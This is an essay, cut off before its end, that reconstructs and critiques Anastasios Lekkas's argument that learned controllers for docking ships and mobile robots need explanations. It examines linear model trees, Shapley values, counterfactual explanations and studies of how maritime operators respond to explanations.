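# Anastasios Lekkas's argument for transparency as a requirement for trustworthy learned controllers

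## Lekkas's argument and the terms it depends on

Anastasios Lekkas is an associate professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim who works on ships and robots that steer themselves. In papers published since 2021, he and his co-authors argue that learned controllers need explanations before anyone uses them where failure is dangerous or costly. A learned controller is a control system that gets its rule for choosing actions from data or trial and error instead of from an engineer's design. No single paper contains the whole argument, so any account of it is a reconstruction. Lekkas is the only author common to all the papers, but the first author is usually a doctoral student, and credit for each step belongs jointly to its authors.

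Lekkas began in classical ship control. He took his doctorate at NTNU in 2014 with a thesis on guidance and path planning. His staff page, NTNU's *Anastasios Lekkas*, lists several papers with Thor Fossen on line-of-sight guidance, which keeps a vessel on its path by aiming it at a point further along. In 2018 he and his doctoral student Andreas Bell Martinsen published two papers that used deep reinforcement learning for the same task. He then managed EXAIGON (2020–2024), an NTNU project on explainable AI, which develops ways to explain models that people cannot readily follow. The project had a budget of 20 million kroner, about $2.2 million, and included the doctoral work of Vilde Gjærum and Sindre Remman, the first authors of the papers on which his argument rests. Since August 2022 Lekkas has directed SFI AutoShip, an eight-year research centre on autonomous shipping. The centre has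 23 partners and a budget of about 240 million kroner (SFI AutoShip 2021). He was still its director at the time of a workshop in March 2026, according to SFI AutoShip's *News & Events*.

### A ship that must dock

Gjærum's main example is a ship approaching a quay. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021) used a controller that Ella-Lovise Rørvik had trained for her master's thesis in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The ship starts up to 400 metres out and has to reach its berth without touching anything. At each step the controller receives the state, nine numbers that describe the situation: the distances to the berth ahead and to the side, the error in heading, three velocities, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and a flag for contact. It outputs the action, which is five numbers: a force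 and an angle for each of the two rotating thrusters at the stern, and a sideways force for the thruster at the bow. The policy is the mapping from state to action.

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns that mapping. A programmer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and the algorithm adjusts the policy over many attempts to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the docking ship γ was 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counted for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The reward function rewarded the ship for nearing the berth and for having the right heading once close, and heavily penalized it for coming near an obstacle. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) report in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent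 Using Linear Model Trees* that the ship stayed away from the berth until the design included a reward for closing the distance, because the berth lies against the harbour wall, which counts as an obstacle. Training took about six million steps.

"Deep" means that the policy is a neural network with several layers. This one has two hidden layers of 400 units each, with 160,000 connections between those two layers alone. It is a black box, meaning that an engineer can read every weight and see which action the network outputs for any state, but cannot readily follow why that state led to that action.

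### The argument in four premises

Put together from the papers, the argument runs as follows:

1. Learned controllers are useful where a ship or its surroundings are hard to model.
2. The deep networks inside them are opaque.
3. Opacity limits their use, for economic, safety and assurance reasons.
4. Explanations help people to verify, correct and supervise these controllers, and to trust them with good reason.

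Hence people need explanations before they put learned controllers to dangerous or costly work.

The evidence supports the claim that learned controllers are useful, but not that they are indispensable. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) makes the case for usefulness most plainly, recommending deep reinforcement learning where nobody can model the system or its environment accurately. Docking seems to fit, since wind and current disturb a slow ship more than a fast one. But Rørvik's controller learned in a simulator that was itself a fairly simple mathematical model, with a rigid hull, three degrees of freedom and constant damping. Learning this way moves the modelling problem into the simulator without removing it. Hand-designed alternatives also exist, some of them Lekkas's own. NTNU's *Annual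 report 2024* for AutoShip includes his work with Simon Lexau and Morten Breivik on docking a large container ship in wind and current with a nonlinear form of the PID controller, which is widely used in classical control engineering. And Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, grant that traditional methods could solve the navigation task they set their learned robot.

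Few people would dispute that deep networks are opaque. Gjærum and colleagues attribute this to the networks' many parameters and interconnections, and even the docking network, which is small by current standards, supports their explanation.

Lekkas's argument depends more on the step from opacity to restricted use. The phrase "economic, safety, and assurance reasons" comes from Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas; assurance is the process of producing evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) has the strongest wording, stating that using deep reinforcement learning to control a real machine during safety-critical operation "is not prudent" because people cannot interpret deep networks. Yet *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*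 (Remman and Lekkas, 2021) lists missing safety guarantees and opacity as separate drawbacks, alongside slow training and reward functions with unwanted side effects. If they are separate, explaining a controller does not supply the missing guarantee, and an authority that requires one may still reject the controller. The paper on real-time counterfactuals does not separate the two problems. It begins with the need for performance and safety guarantees, then attributes the lack of trust mainly to people's failure to understand what the models have learned and how robust they are. The experiments in these papers test how well explanations work, not why owners or authorities reject learned controllers.

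Gjærum and colleagues write that people can use explanations to justify a model's decisions, prevent erroneous actions, improve the model and discover new strategies. A developer would use them to look for faults, and an operator (the seafarer on board or the supervisor on shore) would use them to judge whether to intervene.

### Transparency and explanation

Transparency and explanation, two terms in Lekkas's argument, need to be distinguished. A model is transparent if people can follow it. An explanation is information that a person receives about why a model produced an output, so a model can come with explanations and still be a black box.

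Both docking papers divide transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp it as a whole, and decomposable if a person can grasp every part without extra tools, however large the whole. It is algorithmically transparent if mathematical tools can analyse it. A short formula meets all three definitions. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas imitated the docking network with a linear model tree, which is a branching set of rules with a simple formula at the end of each branch. The tree has 681 of these formulas, and the authors concede that in practice nobody could hold it in mind, though each piece remains readable. Algorithmic transparency is a loose standard, because a neural network is also a mathematical object and neither paper specifies how much analysis is enough.

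In both docking papers, the neural network commands the thrusters while a transparent model, the tree, runs alongside and supplies explanations. Gjærum and colleagues see an advantage in replacing the network with a tree that docked equally well, since the tree's explanations would then be correct beyond doubt, but the network docked better. In the 2025 robot paper, Remman and Lekkas call it "crucial" that decision-making by machine-learning models is transparent, then offer counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that would have led to a different output. These leave the network as opaque as it was, so they do not provide the transparency that Remman and Lekkas call for.

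### Required, enough, or merely useful

A necessary condition for deployment must hold before deployment may go ahead. A sufficient condition is enough by itself to permit deployment. A useful aid makes a sound decision easier but isn't required.

The papers mostly describe the problem in the language of necessity, as with "not prudent". Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas write that understanding the controller's actions requires an explainer for the whole model or, "as a bare minimum", an explanation of each prediction. Their follow-up with Strümke and the designer Ole Andreas Alsos finds a "clear need" for explainable AI in marine robotics. The same researchers claim less for their own methods. The tree can be "a useful component" of digital assurance for autonomous ships. Feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to an output, are "a step towards understanding, or at least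 trusting, the model". The counterfactual method for robots "could be a tool" for debugging. None of them claims that explanations are sufficient, and Gjærum and colleagues hold that the trust required for deployment depends on combining explanations with thorough testing.

These statements are consistent, because someone can believe that understanding is necessary and that each available method provides only a little of it. But the papers never specify how much understanding would satisfy the requirement, so even when a method helps, no one can tell whether it helps enough.

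Research at Lekkas's own centre, AutoShip, also offers a possible alternative to transparency. A 2024 article by Vaaler, Husa and colleagues combines reinforcement learning with predictive safety filters. Such a filter uses a model to predict what each proposed action would lead to, and overrides the action if the result would be dangerous. It could limit the harm done by a network that nobody understands. This does not refute Lekkas's argument, because the filter needs a decent model of the ship, which may not be available where learning is most attractive. But defenders of the argument still have to show that safeguards and testing together would be insufficient without transparency.

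### What an explanation can repair

The statement of aims in NTNU's *EXAIGON* makes the largest claim for explanations. It lists three obstacles to deploying AI systems: lack of transparency and interpretability, lack of robustness, and inability to generalise to situations beyond past experience. It then presents explainable AI as aiming to remedy "these problems" through methods for understanding how black boxes make predictions and where their limits lie. This is reasonable for opacity but not for lack of robustness, because knowing where a controller is fragile does not make it less fragile.

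In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) trained a policy on Mountain Car, a standard exercise where a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has the energy to climb out. They ran the policy from 100 starting states, recorded the activity of a 64-unit layer inside the network, and sorted the resulting trajectories into 42 clusters, on the hypothesis that each held one type of behaviour. Using their knowledge of the physics, they found that the policy made inconsistent choices near the boundary where the car has barely enough energy to reach the top directly and one mistake sends it back to the other hill. The analysis only located this fault, and the improvement came from a hand-written rule that took over from the policy in that region.

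So explanation did help to correct a controller, but only because somebody could write a better rule. That is far harder for a ship whose state is nine numbers than for a car whose state is two, and the difficulty of designing controllers by hand was a reason for learning one.

Explanations help less with generalisation. Gjærum and colleagues point out that a surrogate model (a simpler model fitted to imitate a black box, like their tree) cannot learn behaviour that is absent from its data. Its explanations are therefore weakest in unfamiliar situations, where the controller is also most likely to fail. Counterfactual explanations do better because they can show what the network would do in situations nobody has recorded, though its action there may be wrong.

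Explanations can also mislead. In the first lever paper, Remman and Lekkas trained a robot arm to move a lever and explained its actions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Only some of the results agreed with intuition, and they questioned the method's assumption that the inputs are independent of one another. Remman and colleagues then compared two versions of the method on one network. At one moment when the arm was pushing the lever, the version that assumes independence gave more credit to the distance between gripper and lever, while the version that allows for causal links gave more to the joint angles. They favour the causal version, partly because its results agree better with human intuition. That test is risky because, if a network has learned something unintuitive, the explanation that feels right will be false.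 On its page for its explainable-AI researchers, who include Lekkas, NTNU acknowledges that explanations can be inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Inga Strümke, a co-author of three of these papers, has doubts about the word "trust". In *Intelligence explained*, an interview published by the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, she calls it "meaningless to talk about trusting or having confidence in mechanical processes", and compares it to asking about confidence in a quadratic equation. She still wants explanations, for reasons that do not mention trust: people cannot protect their interests if they do not understand what is going on, models may have found answers that humans have missed, and there are legal requirements. She adds that every explanation simplifies, and that somebody has to decide what to leave out.

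The objection has force even if one doesn't accept her view of machines. People trust a system when they rely on it, but the system is trustworthy only if it deserves that reliance. The phrase "or at least trusting" implies that trust without understanding is a lesser success, but such trust in a bad controller would be a hazard. Explanations also don't dependably raise trust. The maritime *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) found that they improve understanding more consistently than trust.

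If "trustworthiness" replaces "trust", the last premise becomes the claim that explanations help people find out whether a controller deserves reliance. This improves the argument, because an explanation that exposes a fault and lowers everyone's confidence, as the Mountain Car analysis might, now counts as a success. EXAIGON already describes its obstacles in terms of trustworthiness. But the change weakens the claim that transparency is necessary. A controller could deserve reliance even if nobody understands it, so deployment requires evidence, and explanations must be weighed against tests and safeguards as a source of it. Explanations count as evidence only to the extent that they accurately describe the network. The user studies that Gjærum and colleagues call for, on how their displays affect people's trust, would not establish that accuracy.

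## Explanations for developers: a docking ship and a mobile robot

Developers are the easiest people to explain a controller to. Gjærum and colleagues describe them as working in a simulator, where collisions do no harm, with plenty of time and mathematical tools, and looking for situations in which the controller misbehaves. If explanations can reveal what a network has learned, they should do so for developers first.

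Rørvik trained the docking network first to hold a position, then to berth from close by, then to reach the berth from outside the harbour, and finally to complete the whole approach. The reward function left out harbour speed limits and the international collision regulations, which determine when a vessel must give way. No explanation of this network could show that it handles traffic properly, because its training did not reward doing so.

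### Fitting a tree and running it beside the network

The rules in a linear model tree are yes-or-no questions about single variables, which sort the states into regions called leaves. Each leaf has a linear formula for every command. Gjærum and colleagues fitted their trees to the docking network as follows:

1. They ran the network from many starting points and recorded every state together with the five commands that the network produced. For the later trees they used 800 starting points for fitting, 50 for validation and 150 for testing.
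2. A program treated all the recorded states as one group and tried cutting it in two at various thresholds on one variable at a time, for example at some distance from the berth.
3. On each side of each trial cut, the program fitted linear formulas by least squares, with the network's own commands as the target. It kept the cut that left the smallest total error.
4. The program then cut again wherever this promised the most improvement, and stopped when the tree had its maximum number of leaves or when further cuts would leave too few recordings in a group.

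Limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth lets the tree grow deep near the berth, where the manoeuvres are intricate, and stay shallow in open water. The procedure greedily takes the best available cut at each point without looking ahead, so it can miss a good cut that becomes available only after a poor one. Finding the best possible tree would take far too much computation.

Once the tree is running beside the network, the state at each step leads down the branches to one leaf, and the formulas there supply a feature attribution for each command:

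I_f = w_f x_f / Σ_j |w_j x_j|

Here x_f is the value of input f, w_f is its coefficient in the leaf's formula, and the sum runs over all the inputs. In an invented example, the force of the bow thruster depends on three inputs, and the products w_f x_f are 0.6 for the sideways distance to the berth, −0.3 for the heading error and 0.1 for the turning speed. The absolute values of these products add up to 1, so the attributions equal the products. Distance has the largest influence and raises the force, while the heading error lowers it by half as much.

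These attributions are shares, not amounts, and they leave out the constant in each linear formula. Suppose the three products were a tenth as large and the constant were 0.8. The output would be 0.84, nearly all of it from the constant, but the attributions would still be 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. Gjærum and colleagues concede that there is no explanation when a leaf's formula contains only a constant, and that the attribution ignores the path through the tree. If a leaf covers only ships close to the harbour wall, closeness to the wall may be the main reason for a command and still receive a small attribution.

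In one docking run, Gjærum and colleagues found that position and heading relative to the berth mattered most for roughly the first 250 steps. The attributions then changed rapidly until the ship arrived at around step 750, after which the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle dominated. They argue that this last result is correct, because the ship's distance from the berth was by then almost constant and only changing inputs could be causing the commands to change. The argument is sensible, but the formula measures each input's share of a command, not its share of a change in the command, so the attributions were not guaranteed to match this reasoning. The attributions were least decisive in the middle of the run, where the ship does most of its manoeuvring.

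### How closely the trees follow the network

An explanation taken from a tree is reliable only if the tree closely matches the controller. To build the 681-leaf tree, Gjærum and colleagues had to repeatedly let a tree dock the ship by itself, collect more data from failed attempts, and fit a new tree. In the follow-up paper, they fixed the order in which the program could use the variables, starting with position and heading relative to the berth, then the nearest obstacle, then the velocities. This order resembles the logic of a guidance system. Fixing it made the extra rounds unnecessary and produced smaller, more accurate trees.

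| Leaves | Order of variables | Deepest level | Mean error, as % of each command's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 681 | free | 15 | 7.6–9.3 |
| 467 | free | 16 | 3.8–7.8 |
| 312 | fixed | 12 | 1.3–2.2 |
| 100 | fixed | 11 | 1.8–2.7 |

The improvement came from engineering knowledge rather than size, since even the 100-leaf tree was more accurate than the 467-leaf one. But a tree with 100 leaves and five formulas per leaf is still too large to understand as a whole, so Gjærum and colleagues recommend choosing among these trees by accuracy alone.

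The 312-leaf tree had an average error of 2%, but the standard deviation of the error was more than twice the mean absolute error for every command, which suggests many small errors and a few large ones. The large errors may occur in unusual moments, which are the ones a developer looking for faults wants to examine.

Small errors can also add up over a voyage, so it matters whether a tree can dock the ship itself. The follow-up paper is inconsistent about one difficult approach. Its text reports that both trees with a fixed order completed the docking, but the caption labels the same runs as failures. The earlier results are clearer. Gjærum and colleagues report that the 681-leaf tree failed about 3% more often than the network, usually after steering in much the same way. The tree matched the network least well when the network itself failed, and those are the runs a developer would most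 want to understand. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that the tree may have had too little data from those situations, that the situations may be more complex, or that the network had never found a proper strategy for them.

### Explaining the tree instead of the network

The general objection to surrogates is that their explanations may be true of the surrogate but not of the controller. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) raise this objection in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* against simplified models of trained agents, which may not represent the original agent faithfully.

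High fidelity does not fully answer this, because Gjærum and colleagues measured how well the trees reproduce the network's commands, and two models can produce the same commands from different inputs. As the ship nears the berth, it also nears the harbour wall. If both distances shrink together in the recorded data, a formula that uses the distance to the berth will fit about as well as one that uses the distance to the wall. The tree could then match the network's commands almost perfectly while relying on a different distance from the one the network uses.

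Gjærum and colleagues answer that a tree that docks equally well could replace the network. This would remove the gap between the model being explained and the model controlling the ship, although the formula would still ignore the path and the constant. But the answer concedes much as a defence of surrogates, because a good enough tree would make the network unnecessary, while a worse one would leave the explanations in doubt.

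Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already made this point more generally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that always agreed with a black box could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its user may not know where. She also argues that, contrary to common belief, interpretable models need not be less accurate, especially when the inputs are structured and meaningful. She concludes that people should build interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high.

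Docking looks like a favourable case for her because its nine inputs all have physical names. The network docked better than the trees did, which counts against her, but the comparison is not a fair test of her proposal. The trees were trained only to imitate the network, not to dock, and had no access to the reward function. Elsewhere, researchers have trained readable policies directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works with policies that are understandable by design, against 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque policy. One of the 54, by Silva and colleagues, produced decision trees that performed well compared with a neural network. The survey illustrates it with a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, a much easier task than docking, so it is still unclear whether a readable controller could match Rørvik's network. This matters for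 Lekkas's argument because, if one could, the case for transparency would be a case against using the network at all.

### Sharing credit among dependent inputs

Methods that query the network directly avoid the surrogate tree's mistakes, but correlated inputs are still a problem for them. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) compared linear model trees with two such methods, one of them based on Shapley values. The studies of the lever-pulling robot arm best show what can go wrong with Shapley values.

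An input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can form a majority and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though the third party has far fewer seats.

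The full calculation needs the model's output for every subset of inputs, which is 256 subsets for eight inputs and over a million for 20, so in practice programs approximate it. A more basic difficulty is that a trained network cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so the program has to fill the gaps with values from recorded data. The usual method assumes that the inputs are independent and fills the gaps without regard to the inputs already revealed. On a robot arm, this produces impossible situations. The joint angles determine where the gripper is, and therefore its distance from the lever. If the program keeps the present distance but takes the joint angles from another moment, it runs the network on a pose that cannot exist and includes the output in the average.

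In their 2021 study, Remman and Lekkas explained one run of the real arm with a network that had 20 inputs. The current and desired lever angles were the most important inputs in the explanation, which makes sense because the task can't be done without them. The joint angles had surprisingly little importance, although three of the four actions move those joints. Remman and Lekkas could not determine whether this was due to the network or the independence assumption, and they found it difficult to interpret the plots in a way that raised or lowered their trust in the controller.

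The follow-up used a network with eight inputs. Its causal version of the method, which gave the joint angles more credit, fills in the left-out inputs according to an order of cause and effect. But Remman and colleagues had to specify that order themselves, and the software required them to include links they knew were doubtful or false, such as one from the joints to the gripper's opening. When the arm grasped the lever, the causal version gave the lever's angle the least credit overall, which they call "curious" because the arm needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. Knowledge of the machine can therefore improve an attribution, but it also makes the result depend on the analyst's assumptions. Remman and colleagues think that such explanations mainly suit developers and data scientists. Even for them, an attribution is a hypothesis that needs testing.

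Beechey and colleagues identify a further limit in earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning, among which they count the causal lever study. These applications explain which inputs affected an action or a prediction, but not which inputs affected how well the agent performed. In an example from the code-breaking game Mastermind, some inputs influenced the agent's choice of guess but made no difference to its expected reward.

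### Asking what would have changed the robot's action

A developer who suspects a fault usually has a more pointed question than "which inputs mattered?" Why did the robot turn left and not right? Counterfactual explanations address questions of this kind. In the 2025 study, Remman and Lekkas define a counterfactual for an input x as another input x′ such that

f(x′) ∈ B and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

where f is the network, B is the range of actions that the developer asks about, and ε is a small distance. In words, x′ is a situation close to the real one in which the network would have done what the developer specified. Since the network itself computes f(x′), no surrogate stands in between.

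The robot was a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled machine whose LiDAR (a laser scanner) measures the distance to the nearest object in every direction. The network received 180 of these distances, one for every two degrees, along with the distance and direction of a goal. It output a forward speed and a turning speed, each between −1 and 1, which were then converted to the robot's real speeds.

Dependent inputs are a problem here too, because neighbouring laser beams usually hit the same object. When Remman and Lekkas applied DiCE, an existing counterfactual method, the altered readings looked like noise and did not match any possible room. Their own method instead changes the room, describing each virtual obstacle by six numbers for its shape (circle or rectangle), position, orientation and size, and then calculating what the laser would measure. In the three cases below, the program combined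 this virtual scan with the original by keeping the shorter distance for each beam, as if the obstacles had been added to the existing scene.

A genetic algorithm places the obstacles. It starts with 100 random arrangements, feeds the resulting scans to the network, and scores each arrangement by how close the network's action comes to the requested range. The score can also reflect how much the scan differs from the original. The algorithm keeps the best arrangements, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this for up to 100 generations. It rejects any arrangement that puts an obstacle too close to the robot. Remman and Lekkas concede that their comparison with DiCE may favour their own method, which they designed for this type of data.

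In Case 1, the robot stood on an open floor with the goal straight ahead, and Remman and Lekkas asked what would make it reverse. The program took about 206 seconds to generate ten counterfactuals. The four they show all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they put a cardboard box in a similar place, the real robot began by reversing, as predicted. They point out that it would also have been informative if obstacles behind the robot had been enough to make it reverse, because that would have meant the network had learned something irrational.

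In Case 2, Remman and Lekkas tried to make the robot crash. A large box stood in front of it, and the network responded by reversing to the left. They used the program to search for a change that would make the robot drive forward instead, and after about 40 seconds it returned an odd counterfactual with more obstacles in front. They added a small box slightly to the right of the large one. The robot drove forward, as the counterfactual predicted, but did not crash. It made small movements forward and backward, turned right and went around the boxes.

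This is the most important result for the claim that explanations let developers find out what a controller has learned. The explanation was correct, but the developers' expectation was still wrong. A counterfactual describes the network's action in one state, and as soon as the robot moves, all its distances change and the network responds to a new state. Remman and Lekkas also conclude that an action at one step may not predict later behaviour. The tree's attributions and the Shapley values in the lever studies have the same limitation, because they also explain one action at a time. A docking takes around 750 actions, and developers need to know whether the ship will hit the quay at any point during them.

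In Case 2, an extra obstacle ahead made the robot more likely to drive forward. A developer cannot tell from the counterfactual whether this is a harmless quirk or a sign of a fault. In Cases 1 and 2, Remman and Lekkas gave no weight to similarity with the original situation, so the results show changes that would be enough to alter the action, not the smallest such changes.

Case 3 started from the researchers' observation that the robot often turned left. They simulated a box 2.5 metres ahead, for which the network chose a sharp left turn at nearly full speed, and asked what would make it turn right. In all 100 counterfactuals, the added obstacle was on the left. They conclude that the network turns left by default and turns right only when something blocks that way. This makes it less likely that the robot cannot turn right around an obstacle, but it does not explain where the preference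 came from or show whether it is ever dangerous.

A developer can easily wait 40 or 206 seconds for a search, and could run such searches overnight on hundreds of situations. The method may be most useful for generating test cases that somebody then runs to the end. In Case 2, the run with the cardboard boxes, not the explanation, showed whether the robot would crash.

So far the evidence that explanations help developers comes from researchers explaining their own controllers. None of the docking, lever or LiDAR studies reports changing a controller because of an explanation, and none tested whether explanations help other developers find faults faster or more often. These gaps are also common across the field. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières assessed, published up to 2024, only 55 included a user study and only 55 compared their explanations with those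 of another method. Saulières also found 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and just 13 that explain sequences of actions. Lekkas's Mountain Car study, the one in which an analysis led to a better controller, used complete trajectories.

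## Explanations for operators: what to show and how fast

A developer can wait minutes for a counterfactual search to finish, but an operator watching a ship approach a quay may have only seconds. Gjærum and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation's level of detail, speed and form must suit its recipient. According to their paper, Gjærum and the design researcher Ole Andreas Alsos compared the recipients and worked out a display for each, so this step of the argument is mainly theirs.

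| | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Skilled at analysis, may know little about ships | Knows ships, may not be skilled at analysis |
| Time | Unhurried | Must judge in real time |
| Personal risk | None, because the ship is simulated | Possible injury and damage |
| Tools | Analytical and mathematical tools | None |
| Detail | As much as possible | Only what is necessary, since other instruments also need attention |
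| Intervention | Lets the fault happen and studies it | Takes control to prevent an accident |

The last row matters most. Developers look for situations in which the controller misbehaves, which operators hope never to meet. An explanation can help a developer by leading to a better controller next month, but it helps an operator only if it improves a decision now.

The comparison puts the seafarer on board and the supervisor on shore in one column, although they differ on some of these points. Only the seafarer risks injury, can feel the ship move and can look out of the window. A supervisor on shore may depend much more on the display.

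### Forty attributions reduced to four

At each step the linear model tree supplies an attribution for each of eight inputs and each of five commands, which makes 40 numbers. (The ninth input, the flag for contact, served only in training.) Gjærum and colleagues condense them for the operator in three steps:

1. The display draws the thruster commands on a picture of the ship, together with the total force and turning moment, because the force and angle of a thruster make sense only in combination.
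2. For each input, the program adds up the absolute values of its attributions across the five commands.
3. It then adds the inputs together in four groups: distance to the berth (ahead and sideways), velocity (three inputs), obstacle (distance and direction) and heading.

The absolute values remove the direction of each influence. In an invented example, the heading error has an attribution of +0.4 for the force of the bow thruster at one moment and −0.4 at another, and zero for every other command. The heading error raises the force in the first case and lowers it in the second, but the operator sees 0.4 both times. The picture of the ship shows which way the thruster is pushing, but not whether the heading error is a reason for or against that push. The grouping can also hide a cancellation. If the distance ahead has an attribution of +0.3 for a command and the sideways distance has −0.3,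 they cancel out in the tree's formula but add 0.6 to the importance of distance.

The sizes of the four numbers also depend partly on how the inputs are grouped. If all eight inputs mattered equally, velocity would appear three times as important as heading because it combines three inputs. And because the attributions are shares of each command, the commands to an idle thruster count as much as those to a thruster at full power. Gjærum and colleagues point out that a thruster's angle has no effect when its force is zero, but the attributions for that angle are still included in the sum.

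They also warn against confusing an input's importance with its value. High importance for velocity means that velocity played a large part in the choice of action, not that the ship is moving fast. An officer glancing at the screen under pressure could easily make that mistake.

The tree could mislead an operator in two other ways. Its attributions sometimes jump when the ship's state crosses from one leaf to another, so a sudden change on the screen may reflect the tree's structure rather than anything happening in the harbour. The tree's commands can also differ from the network's. The developer's plots shade this difference, but Gjærum and colleagues describe no such signal for the operator, who would need it most when the two disagree.

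They called for user tests of both displays but ran none, so the evidence that explanations help operators has to come from other researchers.

### Understanding, trust and time

Much of that evidence concerns cars. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed 25 studies of explanations in autonomous vehicles, with a median of 40 participants, to see what ship designers could learn from them. All six studies that measured understanding reported a significant improvement, although one of them did no significance test and five used questionnaires that their authors had written for the purpose. The results for trust were mixed:

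- Five of 14 studies found a significant increase.
- Two found an increase that depended on the timing of the explanation or on perceived risk.
- Six found no significant increase.
- One found no effect.

No study found that trust fell, which is less reassuring than it sounds, since explaining a bad system ought to lower it.

A few of these studies recorded what people did. In one, drivers who had received explanations of the system's limitations reacted faster and steered more safely when it failed to act. Explaining limitations is different from giving reasons for a particular action. In another study, participants who received explanations spent less time monitoring the driving and did better at a side task. The experimenters treated reduced monitoring as a sign of trust, but it could be dangerous for an operator, whose job is to monitor.

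Experiments with navigators are closer to Lekkas's case. Researchers in this field usually use "transparency" to mean displaying what a system is doing and why, which is a form of explanation rather than a property of the model. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of information about its decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs. More information improved situation awareness, which means knowing what is nearby, what it means and what will happen next, without increasing mental workload. It also offset the effect of complex traffic on comprehension. But the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and van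 de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical uses.

The thesis that includes this experiment, van de Merwe's *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, calls transparency "an important prerequisite" for safe supervision. The experiment supports the weaker claim that transparency is useful, because it did not establish that supervision is unsafe without it. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) report less uniform results in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, which tested several layers of information on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

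### Why this manoeuvre and not another

An officer may want to know why the system chose one manoeuvre over an obvious alternative. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built explanations that answer this question. Their planner was not a learned controller. It scores each possible route by adding up seven costs, including collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and deviation from the planned course, and it chooses the route with the lowest total. To compare the chosen route τ* with an alternative τ′, the program finds the cost f for which

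f(τ*) − f(τ′)

is most negative, which is where the chosen route has its largest advantage. It then translates that cost into something a navigator would recognise, such as the closest distance to the other ship.

This makes the explanation short but one-sided. Suppose the chosen route scores 2 for collision risk and 5 for breaches of the regulations, the alternative scores 6 and 3, and the other costs are equal. The officer learns that the chosen route passes the other ship at a greater distance, but not that it does worse on the regulations. Because the method considers only the costs that are lower for the chosen route, it can give only reasons to accept a manoeuvre.

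Jose and colleagues showed videos of four encounters to four experienced officers, who could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the proposed manoeuvre. The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the system but were less certain that the explanations contained enough information to decide. Their ratings also suggested a higher workload. One officer ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough, while another expected explanations to save time when several ships were involved.

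In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four participants declined the manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a different manoeuvre that would break a collision rule. The explanations had not made them deferential, but four people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study did not measure how well or how quickly they performed.

Gjærum and colleagues' display more closely resembles the one in Jirak and colleagues' *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), which gave importance scores for speed and rudder. Jirak's team sent an online survey to students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents assessed still images of a clear encounter and then an ambiguous one, first by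 themselves and then with an assistant's advice and the scores.

The respondents generally found the assistant's output easy to understand, but they disagreed more about whether the explanations helped them understand its decisions. Few changed what they intended to do. Their trust in the assistant was moderate and almost identical in the two encounters. Because they rated their trust only after seeing the explanations, the survey cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. The assistant also made no errors for them to catch.

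The explanations in both studies were correct by design, since Jose and colleagues read them directly from the planner's costs and Jirak and colleagues prepared images to match the correct decision. An operator relying on a surrogate model would also have to deal with explanations that might be wrong even when the controller was right.

### What seafarers distrust

Explanations can build confidence only if a lack of explanation worries people. In March 2026, the Norwegian SciTech News article *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* reported on a study by Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of NTNU. They analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships and sorted their concerns into 12 topics.

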